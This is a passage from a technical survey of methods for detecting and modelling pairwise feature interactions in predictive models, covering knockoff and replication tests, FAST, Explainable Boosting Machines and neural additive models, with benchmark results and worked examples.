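Here θⱼₖ is the coefficient of xⱼxₖ. Suppose the vectors for slope and rain have an inner product of 1.5, but a coefficient of 2 fits the data better. A factorisation machine with those vectors has to use 1.5, whereas LIT-LVM can use 2 with a penalty of 0.25λ, or a value in between.

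The pattern helps most when there are more products than cases. In simulations with 1,000 cases and 40 features (780 products), LIT-LVM predicted well, and so did the elastic net, a relative of the lasso that also penalises squared coefficients. With 50 features (1,225 products), the elastic net's error rose sharply, while LIT-LVM's stayed much lower. These data favoured LIT-LVM, because Nemati and colleagues generated the coefficients from vectors of length two. When they added enough noise to the coefficients to destroy the pattern, the extra penalty gave almost no benefit, and a strong penalty made predictions worse.

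LIT-LVM had the best or joint best accuracy on 20 of 22 real datasets when compared with the elastic net, the hierarchical lasso and sparse factorisation machines, though many of the differences were small. On some datasets, its main benefit was avoiding the harm that adding products can cause. On hill-valley, for example, adding all products to the elastic net lowered its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.55, while LIT-LVM scored 0.73, which is within the margin of error of the elastic net without products. Nemati and colleagues measured prediction, so their results don't show how many of the interactions in the fitted models are real.

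### Refitting without interactions

An interaction term can improve predictions even when its features don't interact, because it can approximate a single feature's nonlinear effect. Analysts who want to limit false discoveries need to know how large an interaction score can be when there is no interaction.

Friedman and Popescu obtain this null distribution by refitting the model to artificial data:

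1. Fit an additive model, for example by boosting trees with two leaves.
2. Give each case an artificial outcome, which is its additive prediction plus a residual taken from another case at random.
3. Fit the full model to the artificial data with the same settings as before, and calculate its interaction scores.
4. Repeat with new random residuals, then compare the original scores with the artificial ones.

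The artificial data have the same features and similar noise but no interactions, so any interaction in a model refitted to them is spurious. Because the features keep their correlations, the null scores reflect the false interactions that correlation creates.

The difficulty is the number of refits. The simplest p-value is the rank of the original score among the artificial ones. With B refits, it can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), or about 0.01 for 100 refits. Testing many pairs requires much smaller values. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the false discovery rate however the tests depend on one another, keeps k of m pairs only if their p-values are at most

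0.05k / (m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m))

For three of 1,225 pairs, the sum in brackets is 7.69, and the limit is 0.15/(1,225 × 7.69), or about 0.000016. A rank that low requires at least about 63,000 refits. Gao and Sun calculate that these would take about five days on one graphics processor, at seven seconds each.

The number of refits depends on the correction. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction leaves out the sum in brackets and would need about 8,200 refits, or 16 hours, but its guarantee does not hold for every kind of dependence between tests. Fitting a normal curve to the null scores avoids the limit, but the scores may not follow that curve.

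### Knockoffs and leaving features out

DIAMOND avoids repeated refits by training one model on the real features together with an artificial copy of each, called a knockoff. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but it is related to the outcome only through those correlations. Pairs that include a knockoff cannot be real interactions, so DIAMOND bases its cutoff on how high those pairs score.

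Making good knockoffs requires a model of how all the features vary together. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024), which introduced DIAMOND, reports that four ways of generating them controlled the false discovery rate and had similar power on simulated data. Changing the interaction score, for example from Expected Hessians to Integrated Hessians, also made little difference.

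Knockoffs can fail to screen out false interactions when the real features have curved main effects. A fitted model can represent a small part of two such effects as a weak interaction between the features. The knockoffs have no main effects, so their interaction scores stay lower and the false pair is selected. In tests by Gao and Sun on data without interactions, 96% of the false pairs that DIAMOND selected with boosted trees joined two features with main effects.

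iLOCO, which Little, Zheng and Allen proposed in 2025, measures interactions by their effect on prediction error. It compares the full model with models trained without xⱼ, without xₖ and without both. Suppose the outcome is x₁x₂, with independent features of mean zero and variance 1. Removing either feature raises the mean squared error by 1, and removing both also raises it by 1. The separate increases add up to 2, which exceeds the joint increase by 1, so there is an interaction. If the outcome is x₁ + x₂, the joint increase is 2 and the difference is zero.

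One version, iLOCO-Split, trains new models for every pair of features. Another, iLOCO-MP, trains thousands of small models on random subsets of cases and features, then compares the ones that lack the features in question. iLOCO-MP takes less computation when there are many features, but it can produce a nonzero score even when the true function is additive, because leaving out the models that use xⱼ changes how often the other features appear in the models that remain.

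### Replication on separate data

LENS, the method of Gao and Sun, tests whether a second model learns the same interaction from different cases. It needs two trained models, whatever the number of features:

1. Divide the cases into discovery, confirmation and evaluation sets, and train a model on the discovery set.
2. Calculate a residual table for every pair in this model, by removing the main effects from its partial dependence surface. The pair's strength is the square root of its interaction variance.
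3. Fix these tables and the minimum strength for each pair. Then train a second model on the confirmation set with the same learning algorithm.
4. Calculate the second model's residual tables, taking the values of the other features from the evaluation set.
5. Compare the two tables cell by cell to find how much of the discovery pattern the second model reproduces.
6. Test whether the reproduced strength is above the minimum, and apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to all the pairs.

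The share of the pattern that the second model reproduces is

θ = mean of (discovery residual × confirmation residual) / mean of (discovery residual)²

The invented landslide table for steepness and rain shows how this works. The residuals for a dry year are the same numbers with opposite signs, so only the wet year is needed here:

| Wet-year residual | Discovery model | Confirmation model, case A | Confirmation model, case B |
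|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Moderate | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.17 |
| Steep | +0.20 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Share reproduced, θ | | 0.75 | 0 |

In case A, the second model also gives rain its largest effect on steep ground, and it reproduces three quarters of the pattern. In case B, the second model's interaction is about as strong as the discovery model's but has a different shape, and it reproduces none of the pattern. Comparing only the strengths would have made case B look like a successful replication.

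The reproduced strength is θ times the discovery strength, which is 0.75 × 0.14 = 0.11 in case A. To pass, it has to be significantly above the largest of three limits:

- a quarter of the pair's own discovery strength;
- a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs;
- 2% of the standard deviation of the discovery model's predictions.

LENS calculates θ separately for each evaluation case and computes a standard error from the spread of these values. With thousands of evaluation cases, p-values can be extremely small without any refits. For 50 features, the method makes about 1.7 billion predictions, which takes around four minutes. The same processor would need five days for 63,000 refits.

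Each model is trained on only part of the data, a third in the tests, so weak interactions are harder to confirm. LENS also misses any interaction that cancels out over the other features, because it works with averaged surfaces.

### Why replication needs a minimum strength

Training on separate cases removes errors caused by noise, since two independent samples rarely produce the same accidental pattern, but errors that the learning algorithm makes every time remain.

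Gao and Sun give an example with two features that are each −1 or 1, and a true function a·x₁ + b·x₂. Suppose a tree with three leaves splits on x₁ first and then splits on x₂ only where x₁ = 1. It predicts

a·x₁ + (b/2)·x₂ + (b/2)·x₁x₂

The product is an artefact of having too few leaves. A tree of the same shape trained on other cases would have the same artefact, so θ would be close to 1. Adding trees shrinks the artefact, but the share that a second model reproduces can stay near 1 however small the artefact gets. Gao and Sun prove that a rule based on θ alone can keep arbitrarily weak patterns.

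Comparing a pair with the other pairs does not solve this if no interaction is real, because then every strength is an artefact and the typical strength is tiny too. The third limit therefore uses the spread of the predictions. On additive data with 50 features, LENS with a neural network kept an average of 403 of the 1,225 pairs when Gao and Sun removed this limit, and none when they restored it.

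With enough evaluation cases, the formal guarantee limits the rate at which LENS selects pairs whose reproduced strength is below the minimum. It does not ensure that a selected interaction exists in the process that generated the data.

The minimum matters far more than the significance level. Changing the significance level from 0.01 to 0.2 altered none of the lists in the synthetic tests. Lowering the minimum from 2% to 1% made LENS return a false pair in 33% of the additive runs with boosted trees, up from 6%. Raising the minimum to 5% made LENS miss about 30% of the interactions it had found on the benchmark functions.

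### How well the methods rank pairs

Gao and Sun first tested rankings without any cutoff. They used twelve functions with known interactions, generated 10,000 cases from each, and repeated this 32 times. The measure is the average share of true pairs that appear in the top 15:

| Score | Model | Share of true pairs in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction variance | Boosted trees | 0.88 |
| TreeSHAP interaction values | Boosted trees | 0.87 |
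| H-statistic | Boosted trees | 0.48 |
| Interaction variance | Neural network | 0.95 |
| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | 0.94 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Neural network | 0.67 |

For each type of model, all the scores were computed from the same fitted models, so any differences are due to the scoring methods. Interaction variance needs only predictions, yet it did as well as methods that use tree structure or network derivatives. The H-statistic did much worse because it divides by a total that includes main effects. In one run with 435 pairs, the ten pairs that truly interact had the ten largest interaction variances, but only five of them were in the H-statistic's top 15.

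### How well the methods choose a list

The tests of complete lists used 20,000 cases and 20 repetitions. In the additive design, the outcome is sin x₆ + 0.5x₇² + 0.5x₈ plus noise, and every selected pair is false. The sparse design adds three interactions:

1.5x₀x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.75x₄x₅

The features are independent with means of zero, and x₀ to x₅ appear nowhere else, so these are pure products, which heredity tends to miss. Both designs have 50 features. A third set of tests used the ten formulas from the Neural Interaction Detection paper, with 30 features and no noise.

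| Method | Additive: runs with a false pair | Sparse: false discovery proportion | Sparse: power | Ten formulas: false discovery proportion | Ten formulas: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, boosted trees | 10% | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| LENS, network | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| DIAMOND, boosted trees | 90% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, network | 65% | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
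| H-statistic, 100 refits | 100% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| iLOCO-Split | 45% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| iLOCO-MP | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| FAST | 30% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

On the sparse design, LENS with boosted trees returned exactly the three true pairs in 19 of 20 runs. The H-statistic and iLOCO-Split also found all three, but their lists averaged 74 and 399 pairs. FAST, which ranks pairs for a GA2M, chose its list length by validation error and kept the maximum of 20 pairs every time. Most of its false pairs contained a feature with a main effect, so the extra terms probably improved predictions by fitting the part of that feature's curve that the main-effect terms had missed.

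The H-statistic results use a normal approximation to the null scores. With rank p-values from 100 refits instead, the H-statistic kept no pairs in any of 440 runs, as expected from the calculation of 63,000 refits. The normal approximation has the opposite problem: it keeps too many pairs because it fits the null scores badly. An irrelevant pair's score is a ratio of two numbers near zero, so it can be high in one fit and low in the next.

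On the ten formulas, DIAMOND's false discovery proportion stayed well below the 0.2 limit that Gao and Sun set, which is consistent with DIAMOND's own paper. The proportion far exceeded 0.2 on the additive design, which has no interactions, so selecting any pair makes it 1. Lowering the limit to 0.05 barely changed the lists of pairs DIAMOND selected.

The benchmark counts two features as a true pair if they share a term in the formula, however weak their interaction. By this count, LENS misses more than a third of the true pairs in the ten formulas. Gao and Sun calculated the true interaction strengths and found that 40 of the 104 pairs had strengths below 2% of the function's standard deviation, including two with no interaction at all. Of the 64 stronger pairs, which they call material, LENS found 91% with boosted trees and all of them with the network, while DIAMOND found 45% to 47%.

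That comparison favours LENS, because the 2% used to define a material pair is also the minimum that LENS uses. Gao and Sun developed the method, chose the sparse and additive designs, and set the minimum using pilot runs that they left out of the results. But the threshold does not explain the whole gap. With a 1% definition, LENS found 76% to 81% of the pairs and DIAMOND found 38%. When all 104 pairs were counted, LENS still had about twice the power of DIAMOND. The very low false discovery proportions are less certain to carry over to real data, where interactions may not divide so clearly into strong and negligible ones. In the sparse design, the true pairs reproduced a median of 24% of the spread of the predictions, while the false pairs that appeared without the 2% minimum reproduced about 0.1%.

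Gao and Sun also removed parts of LENS to see which ones mattered. Without the second model, lists from boosted trees on the sparse design doubled to about six pairs. Requiring only that the interaction also be strong in the second model barely helped, because two models often both have some interaction for a pair but with different shapes. Dropping the significance test and keeping every pair whose estimated strength passed the minimum gave almost the same lists as the full method. The test would matter more with fewer evaluation cases.

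### Correlated proxies

Replication is least informative when one feature nearly duplicates another. For example, local relief is high where slopes are steep, so a model may represent part of a slope–rain interaction as an interaction between relief and rain. A second model trained on other cases may do the same, in which case the false relief–rain pair replicates.

To test this, Gao and Sun generated data with one real interaction, x₀x₁, and added noisy copies of both features with a correlation of 0.9. They counted any pair that included a copy as false. With boosted trees and 50 features, LENS always found the true pair but usually selected two false pairs with it, for a false discovery proportion of 0.67. With a neural network, the proportion was 0.03, and LENS returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs across the three numbers of features tested. The boosted trees had modeled part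 of the interaction using the copies, while the networks had mostly used the original features.

DIAMOND's false discovery proportions were 0.35 with trees and 0.12 with a network, both lower than that of LENS with boosted trees, but it found the true pair in only 55% and 20% of runs, respectively. It often returned an empty list, which counts as having no false discoveries. More than 98% of the pairs that the H-statistic and both versions of iLOCO selected were false.

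Raising the minimum strength is a poor remedy because it also removes many real interactions. The second boosted-tree model reproduced the proxies at about a seventh of the true pair's strength, and raising the third limit from 2% to 10% removed nearly all of them. But the same change lost 84% of the material pairs in the ten formulas, because many real interactions are as weak as these proxies. Gao and Sun suggest, but have not tested, that confirming boosted trees with a different kind of model, such as a neural network, would probably remove the proxies, along with any real interaction that only one kind of model can represent.

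## Additive models with pairwise terms

An analyst who has chosen some interactions to keep can add them to an additive model without giving up its curves. The usual form is the GA2M:

g(μ) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The first sum runs over features and the second over the selected pairs. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced the GA2M and a fast way to choose the pairs.

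A product term has one adjustable number, while each pair in a GA2M gets a surface that can take almost any shape. In practice the surface is often a table, which has 4,096 cells if each feature is divided into 64 intervals. Such a surface can represent an effect of saturation that begins only above a gradient of 0.5, or the curved wetness effect that the product S × W missed. The Himalayan landslide study uses a narrower kind of term, which depends only on the value of a product. Unlike a surface, that term must contribute the same amount for 3 metres of rain on a gradient of 0.2 as for 1 metre on a gradient of 0.6, because both products are 0.6.

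This freedom requires more data, because only nearby cases help to estimate each part of a surface, whereas every case helps to estimate a product coefficient.

### Main effects first, then pairs

Ideally, one would fit the best additive model, fit a surface to its residuals for every pair, add the pair that reduces the error most, refit everything and repeat. With 100 features, each round would mean fitting nearly 5,000 surfaces. Lou and colleagues therefore use two stages:

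1. Fit the main effects by boosting until they stop improving, then freeze them.
2. Score every pair on the residuals with a quick method called FAST, keep the highest-scoring pairs, and fit a surface for each by boosting on the residuals.

Scoring the pairs only once can select redundant ones. Richman and colleagues froze an additive model of French motor insurance claims and measured how much each pair would improve it. The best pair was bonus-malus level (a score for claims history) with vehicle brand, followed by bonus-malus level with region. A single ranking would have picked the region pair second, but once the first pair was in the model, the best addition was bonus-malus level with driver age.

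### How FAST scores a pair

FAST scores a pair of features without fitting a surface to them. It makes one cut on each feature, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts each case's residual as the mean for its quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and scores the pair by the best one.

If quadrant r has nᵣ cases whose residuals add up to Sᵣ, the prediction there is Sᵣ/nᵣ, and the squared error that remains is

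Σ residual² − Σ Sᵣ²/nᵣ

The first sum is the same for all pairs, so FAST only has to find the cuts that make the second sum largest.

Suppose there are 90 hillsides, ten in each combination of steepness and rainfall, and the residuals in each cell have these sums:

| | Dry | Normal | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | +3 | +1 | −4 |
| Moderate | +3 | +1 | −4 |
| Steep | −6 | −2 | +8 |

Every row and column adds up to zero because the model has already fitted the main effects. FAST converts the table into running totals, so that each entry is the sum of all the cells above it and to its left, including its own:

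| | Dry | Up to normal | Up to wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Up to moderate | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Up to steep | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Take the cuts between moderate and steep and between normal and wet. The running total gives the sum for the first quadrant directly, which is 8. Subtracting from the row, column and grand totals gives −8, −8 and 8 for the others. A similar table of counts gives 40, 20, 20 and 10 cases, so the score is

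64/40 + 64/20 + 64/20 + 64/10 = 14.4

The other three combinations of cuts score 8.1, 3.6 and 2.0, so the pair's score is 14.4. A full surface with nine separate cells would reduce the squared error by 15.6, so four quadrants achieve 92% of that reduction.

Because of the running totals, FAST reads the data once per pair and then computes only a few sums for each combination of cuts. Lou and colleagues divide each feature into eight intervals, so each pair has 49 combinations of cuts. In their tests, more intervals made false interactions harder to distinguish from weak true ones, and fewer intervals hid some kinds of interaction.

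### How well FAST works

Lou and colleagues compared FAST with slower methods on 10,000 simulated cases with ten features and 11 interacting pairs. FAST ranked ten of the true pairs highest but placed a false pair above the eleventh true pair, whose interaction was very weak. Additive Groves ranked all 11 correctly but took almost a week. FAST took about ten seconds, nearly all of it spent fitting the main effects.

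Larger problems need far more data. With 100 features, and so 4,950 pairs, FAST needed about a million cases to reach an average precision of 0.7. (Average precision is 1 when every true pair ranks above every false one.)

The four-quadrant model can also fit main effects. If steep ground still has positive residuals on average after the first stage, every pair that includes slope gets a higher score. Most of FAST's false selections in Gao and Sun's tests involved a feature with a main effect, so leftover main effects probably contributed to them.

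Lou and colleagues also compared pairs selected by FAST with pairs chosen at random. On Pole, a telecommunications dataset, adding 1,000 random pairs cut the additive model's root mean squared error from 21.6 to 11.4, and adding the top 1,000 pairs from FAST cut it to 10.6. Random selection did well there because it included most of the 1,128 possible pairs of the dataset's 48 features. On Gisette, an image dataset with 5,000 features and 12.5 million possible pairs, random pairs lowered the error rate from 3.95% to 3.53%, and pairs from FAST lowered it to 2.91%. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs.

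### Fitting the surfaces

Ordinary decision trees build the surfaces poorly because they choose one cut at a time. The first stage ends when no cut on a single feature reduces the error any further, so the tree's first cut would be arbitrary. Lou and colleagues instead use small trees with three cuts. They cut one feature, then find the best cut on the other feature for each side. They try every position for the first cut, with either feature first. Boosting adds many of these trees together.

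This stage can correct some of FAST's mistakes. In one simulation, x₁ and x₂ interacted, and x₆ was a near-copy of x₁, with a correlation of 0.95. FAST selected the false pair of x₂ and x₆, but the pair's weight fell quickly as boosting continued because the surface for x₁ and x₂ fit the same residuals better.

### The Explainable Boosting Machine

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), part of the open-source package InterpretML, is a widely used implementation of the GA2M. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the EBM fits the main effects by cyclic boosting, which improves one feature's curve at a time and cycles through all the features repeatedly. A low learning rate keeps each improvement small, so the order of the features hardly matters.

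The learning rate affects how evenly the model splits an effect between two identical features. Suppose each step removes a share r of the remaining error that the feature can explain. The first feature removes r, the second removes r of what is left, and the two keep alternating. The first feature eventually receives 1/(2 − r) of the total effect. With r = 1 it receives everything, and with r = 0.5 it receives 67%. With r = 0.04, the current default learning rate for regression, it receives 51%, so the two curves are almost the same.

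The current default settings appear to mix these cyclic steps with greedy ones, which update the term that helps most. Greedy steps may favour the slightly better of two similar features, so the even split is less certain.

The finished model is a set of tables. To make a prediction, the software looks up one number for each curve and each surface, adds them to the constant and applies the inverse of the link function.

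The default number of interactions has grown. The EBM included none by default until January 2021, when the number became ten, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*. InterpretML later set it to 0.9 times the number of features. The current defaults in InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* are three times the number of features for classification and five times for regression. A classifier with the Himalayan study's 15 features would therefore have surfaces for 45 of the 105 possible pairs.

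These defaults are a compromise between accuracy and readability. For classification, InterpretML's guide suggests that accuracy is best with about 3.5 times as many interactions as features, which is close to the default. For regression, accuracy is best with 25 to 50 times as many, which the guide describes as too many to interpret in most cases. It recommends starting with more interactions than the analyst wants and then dropping the less important ones.

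### Neural pair terms

Neural additive models replace each curve with a small neural network that receives one feature. To include interactions, they add a two-input network for each pair of features. Neural basis models use fewer parameters because all the pairs share one network. This network produces a few hundred basis surfaces, and each pair's surface is a weighted sum of them.

Including every pair soon requires too many parameters or too much computation. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, calculate that a neural additive model with 500 features and all their pairs has 850 million parameters. The basis version has only 25 million, but needs 9.7 billion multiplications for each prediction. In their tests, neither version could run with more than about 100 features.

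One method fixes the number of pair networks in advance and lets training choose their inputs. Each input starts as a weighted mixture of all the features, and training gradually shifts the weight onto one of them. With 500 features, a model with 500 single-feature networks and 500 pair networks has 7.5 million parameters. Unlike FAST, the method chooses the pairs and fits their surfaces at the same time.

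On a dataset with 4,296 features, the model with 500 pairs was 80.1% accurate, compared with 78.0% for the same kind of model without pairs and 78.3% for an EBM with pairs. Boosted trees with no limit on interactions reached 82.0%. On another dataset, with 2,000 features, pairs made almost no difference. Kishimoto and colleagues note that their method has little advantage with fewer than 100 features.

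The Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Network of Richman and colleagues also uses one network for all pairs. It represents each feature as a short list of numbers and gives each pair its own learned list, called an interaction token. The shared network takes the two features' lists and the pair's token as input, so its output can depend on which pair it is given. The model limits this output to between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by the pair's weight. For the nine features in the French insurance data, the model has 4,147 parameters in total.

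An additive model lowered the test loss on these data by 1.49 relative to a model with no features, measured in hundredths of a unit of Poisson deviance (an error measure for counts). A single pairwise network lowered it by about 1.7 on average, and the average of ten networks lowered it by 1.78. Interactions may not account for all of the networks' further improvement over the additive model, because the networks' main effects can also differ in shape from the additive model's curves.

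GRAND-SLAMIN (2023) builds its curves and surfaces from trees whose splits are smooth enough to train like a neural network. According to Koike (2026) in *BAM*, the model selects a small number of feature pairs during training, under constraints on which pairs it may include.

### Taking pairs from a foundation model

TabDistill, the method of Jia and colleagues, gets its candidate interactions from TabPFN, the network pretrained on synthetic tables. It works in four steps:

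1. Give TabPFN the dataset.
2. For each case, use SPEX to find the most important interactions in TabPFN's prediction, with a budget of 500 masked versions of the case.
3. Count how often each interaction appears across the cases.
4. Give the most frequent ones to an EBM, which fits their terms from the original data.

The final model is still an EBM, so users don't need TabPFN to make predictions. But the EBM may include spurious interactions that TabPFN has learned.

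FAST was among the nine methods that Jia and colleagues compared on 79 datasets (35 for regression and 44 for classification). They tested each method by fitting EBMs with one to eight interactions. The table shows FAST beside the standard version of TabDistill, which uses the Faith-Banzhaf index:

| Average rank (lower is better) | TabDistill | FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, mean absolute error, all settings | 3.52 | 4.64 |
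| Regression, one interaction | 1.82 | 3.56 |
| Regression, eight interactions | 4.23 | 4.91 |
| Classification, F1 score, all settings | 3.05 | 3.81 |

TabDistill's advantage was largest with only one interaction allowed in the model on the regression tasks, and with three on the classification tasks. FAST did slightly better on AUROC with five or six interactions.

Average ranks don't show how large the gains are. Because seven of the nine methods were versions of TabDistill, FAST would rank seven places lower even if all seven beat it only slightly. In the one example with detailed results, predicting prices of used Fiat 500 cars with ten interactions, TabDistill's mean absolute error was 536 and FAST's was 540, a difference of less than 1%.

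TabDistill can also choose interactions among three or more features, while FAST considers only pairs. Five of the ten interactions TabDistill chose for the Fiat data involved more than two features, including one that combined car model, age, latitude and longitude. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether TabDistill is better at choosing pairs or benefits from larger terms, which are harder to read.

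TabDistill's selections were more stable than FAST's. When Jia and colleagues selected eight interactions using 200 to 400 samples instead of 500, 75% to 88% of TabDistill's original selections remained, compared with 55% to 60% of FAST's. But TabDistill takes much more computation, and the main comparison used only small datasets, with fewer than 2,000 cases each.

### Reading a heat map

A heat map shows a surface with one feature on each axis and the term's contribution as colour. For a purified surface, the colour shows how much the pair adds to or subtracts from the sum of the two curves, not the total effect of the two features.

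For example, a reader has to combine two plots to find the effect of rain on steep ground in the earlier invented table of log-odds. Between a dry and a wet year, the rain curve rises by 0.4 and the steep row of the heat map also rises by 0.4, so the total effect is 0.8. The gentle row falls by 0.2, so rain still raises the log-odds there, but only by 0.2.

Readers need a purified surface because a raw one can also contain main effects, even in a model that fits them first. If the surface contains part of the rain curve, every row of the heat map will rise from dry to wet, even if rain and steepness do not interact.

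Purification also matters for ranking and removing terms. Lou and colleagues rank terms by the standard deviation of their contributions, and main effects inside a surface inflate it. Deleting an unpurified surface also removes the main effects in it. InterpretML includes a function for purifying surfaces.

### Whether dozens of surfaces are readable

Lou and colleagues argue that a GA2M stays intelligible because each of its terms can be plotted as a curve or surface. Together, these plots show the whole model exactly, whereas a partial dependence plot summarises a black box and may hide some of its behaviour. No single flat plot can completely show a three-feature term, but explanations of single predictions can still list the exact contributions of such terms.

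The whole model can still be hard to understand even when each term can be plotted. If a model has three times as many pairs as features, each feature appears in six pairs on average, and with five times as many it appears in ten. To learn how rain affects one hillside in a 45-pair landslide model, a reader would typically have to combine the rain curve with slices of six heat maps.

Lou and colleagues suggest focusing on the most important terms. Their models contained up to 1,000 pairs, and their case study on ranking web search results displayed the top ten. Looking only at the largest terms can be misleading, because many small ones can add up. If 1,000 terms each have a standard deviation of 0.01 and are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.32. Refitting the model with only the top ten pairs would show how much accuracy the others add. If the loss is small, readers can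 use the smaller model and examine every pair in it.

Koike objects to the shapes of the surfaces as well as their number. Free surfaces often have irregular contours and sharp local changes, which make them hard to check against expert knowledge. In an EBM fitted to the *Titanic* data with only half as many pairs as features, Koike still found that the number of plots obscured the overall picture and that the shapes for age and fare hid the underlying trends.

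Individual predictions are easier to read because, even with 60 terms, an analyst can sort the contributions to one prediction and look at the largest. This may be enough to explain a decision to the person it affects, but someone who wants to check the model before using it has to understand the surfaces.

Lou and colleagues describe their plots as intelligible to experts, and Koike describes an EBM's plots as hard to grasp, but both relied on their own judgement of example plots and did not test readers. Their results do not establish how many surfaces people can use.

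### Replacing free surfaces with simple hills

Koike's alternative, the bivariate additive model (BAM), allows each pair only a single smooth hill or valley:

f = a × exp(−d²/2)

Here a is the height, which is negative for a valley, and d is the distance from the centre, measured along two axes that can rotate and stretch. The contours are ellipses, except that the width can differ on the two sides of each axis. Eight numbers describe the shape: the height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle and four widths. BAM learns during training which features to use, much as the model of Kishimoto and colleagues does. Because the result depends on the random starting values, Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the run with the lowest training error.

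A BAM for the *Titanic* data has three components. The first raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, the second lowers it for older passengers in third class, and the third raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. The constant is −0.010, and for one passenger the components contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. These add up to log-odds of about −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival.

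Koike compared a larger version, with 15 components, with other models on six datasets. The table gives four of them. The first three columns show root mean squared error, where lower is better, and the last shows AUROC:

| | California house prices | Bike rentals | Wine quality | *Titanic* survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM without pairs | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 | 0.857 |
| BAM | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 | 0.869 |
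| GRAND-SLAMIN | 0.564 | 58.0 | 0.704 | 0.868 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 | 0.865 |

BAM did best relative to the additive EBM on bike rentals, where its 15 components achieved about two thirds of the improvement that the EBM gained from adding 65 pairwise surfaces to its 13 curves. BAM was less accurate than the additive EBM on California house prices, wine quality and the two datasets not shown. The differences on *Titanic* are well within the variation between test sets. Koike did not tune the competing models and replaced GRAND-SLAMIN's usual training procedure with a simpler one, so GRAND-SLAMIN's scores may understate what it can do.

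Each of BAM's components is easy to describe on its own, but the components do not separate interactions from main effects. BAM has a single-feature curve only when a component happens to choose the same feature twice, so the hills have to represent both main effects and interactions. In the *Titanic* model, the effect of being a woman is split between the first and third components, and a reader has to add them to find it. Purification would separate the main effects, but the remaining surfaces would no longer be simple hills.

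## How much interactions add to predictive accuracy

To measure what interactions add, an analyst should compare two models that differ only in whether they allow interactions, using data not used to train either. People often compare a linear model with a black box, but a black box can fit curves as well as interactions, so its advantage may come from either. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and treating additive models as a step between linear models and more complex ones. The change in accuracy from the linear model to the additive model then measures what curves add, and the change after including interactions measures what interactions add.

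### Separating curves from interactions

Friedman and Popescu made both steps on their simulated data, in which eight of 100 features affected the outcome. They divided each model's average absolute error by the error from always predicting the median:

| | Error in predicting outcomes | Error against the true function |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Additive model | 0.61 | 0.43 |
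| Model with interactions | 0.49 | 0.18 |

Curves account for 0.08 of the 0.20 improvement between the first and last rows, so attributing the whole improvement to interactions would overstate their contribution.

The two columns differ because the outcomes contain noise, with a standard deviation half that of the true function. If the outcomes are roughly normally distributed, even the true function would have an error of about 0.45 in the first column. Interactions lowered the error in that column by only 20%, although they reduced the model's distance from the true function by 58%. With real data, only the first column can be calculated because the true function is unknown.

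Results on French motor insurance claims are similar. Richman and colleagues report test losses of 25.445 with no features, 24.102 for a linear model, 23.956 for an additive model and 23.667 for their ensemble of pairwise networks, in hundredths of a unit of Poisson deviance. Replacing straight-line effects with curves accounts for a third of the gap between the linear model and the pairwise networks, even though the linear model already included some hand-made features. An ensemble of ordinary networks, which can combine any number of features, scored 23.783, worse than the pairwise networks, so these results provide no evidence that claims depend on interactions among three or more features.

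### Insurance claims at three sample sizes

Gao and Sun used the same insurance data, with 678,013 policies, nine features and 36 pairs. Their black box was an ensemble of boosted trees, and their additive model used trees with two leaves. They took residual tables from the black box and added them to the additive model, fitting one coefficient per pair. The selected pairs are those that LENS kept because a second model reproduced them. The table gives the average deviance on held-out policies over five splits of the data, where lower is better:

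| Policies used to train each model | 20,000 | 50,000 | 184,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.3159 | 0.3145 | 0.3128 |
| With selected pairs | 0.3132 (about 7 pairs) | 0.3117 (9 pairs) | 0.3095 (12 pairs) |
| With all 36 pairs | 0.3143 | 0.3119 | 0.3091 |
| Black box | 0.3173 | 0.3100 | 0.3055 |

With the most data, the 12 selected pairs gave 90% of the improvement that all 36 gave, and closed 45% of the gap between the additive model and the black box. The rest of the gap does not necessarily come from interactions among three or more features, because Gao and Sun kept the shape of each residual table fixed, and a GA2M that refitted the surfaces might do better.

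The selected pairs reduced deviance by only about 1%. But most of the deviance in claims data is due to chance, since few drivers have an accident in any given year. Richman and colleagues found that all the main effects together reduced deviance by only 6%.

With 20,000 policies, the black box was less accurate than the additive model, but adding selected feature pairs from the black box to the additive model gave better accuracy than either model alone. The black box had learned real interactions along with a lot of noise, and selection removed much of the noise. The comparison somewhat favours the selected pairs, because Gao and Sun chose them and fitted their coefficients using a second set of 20,000 policies that neither the black box nor the additive model used. The model with all 36 pairs also used the second set, but it did worse than the model with about seven.

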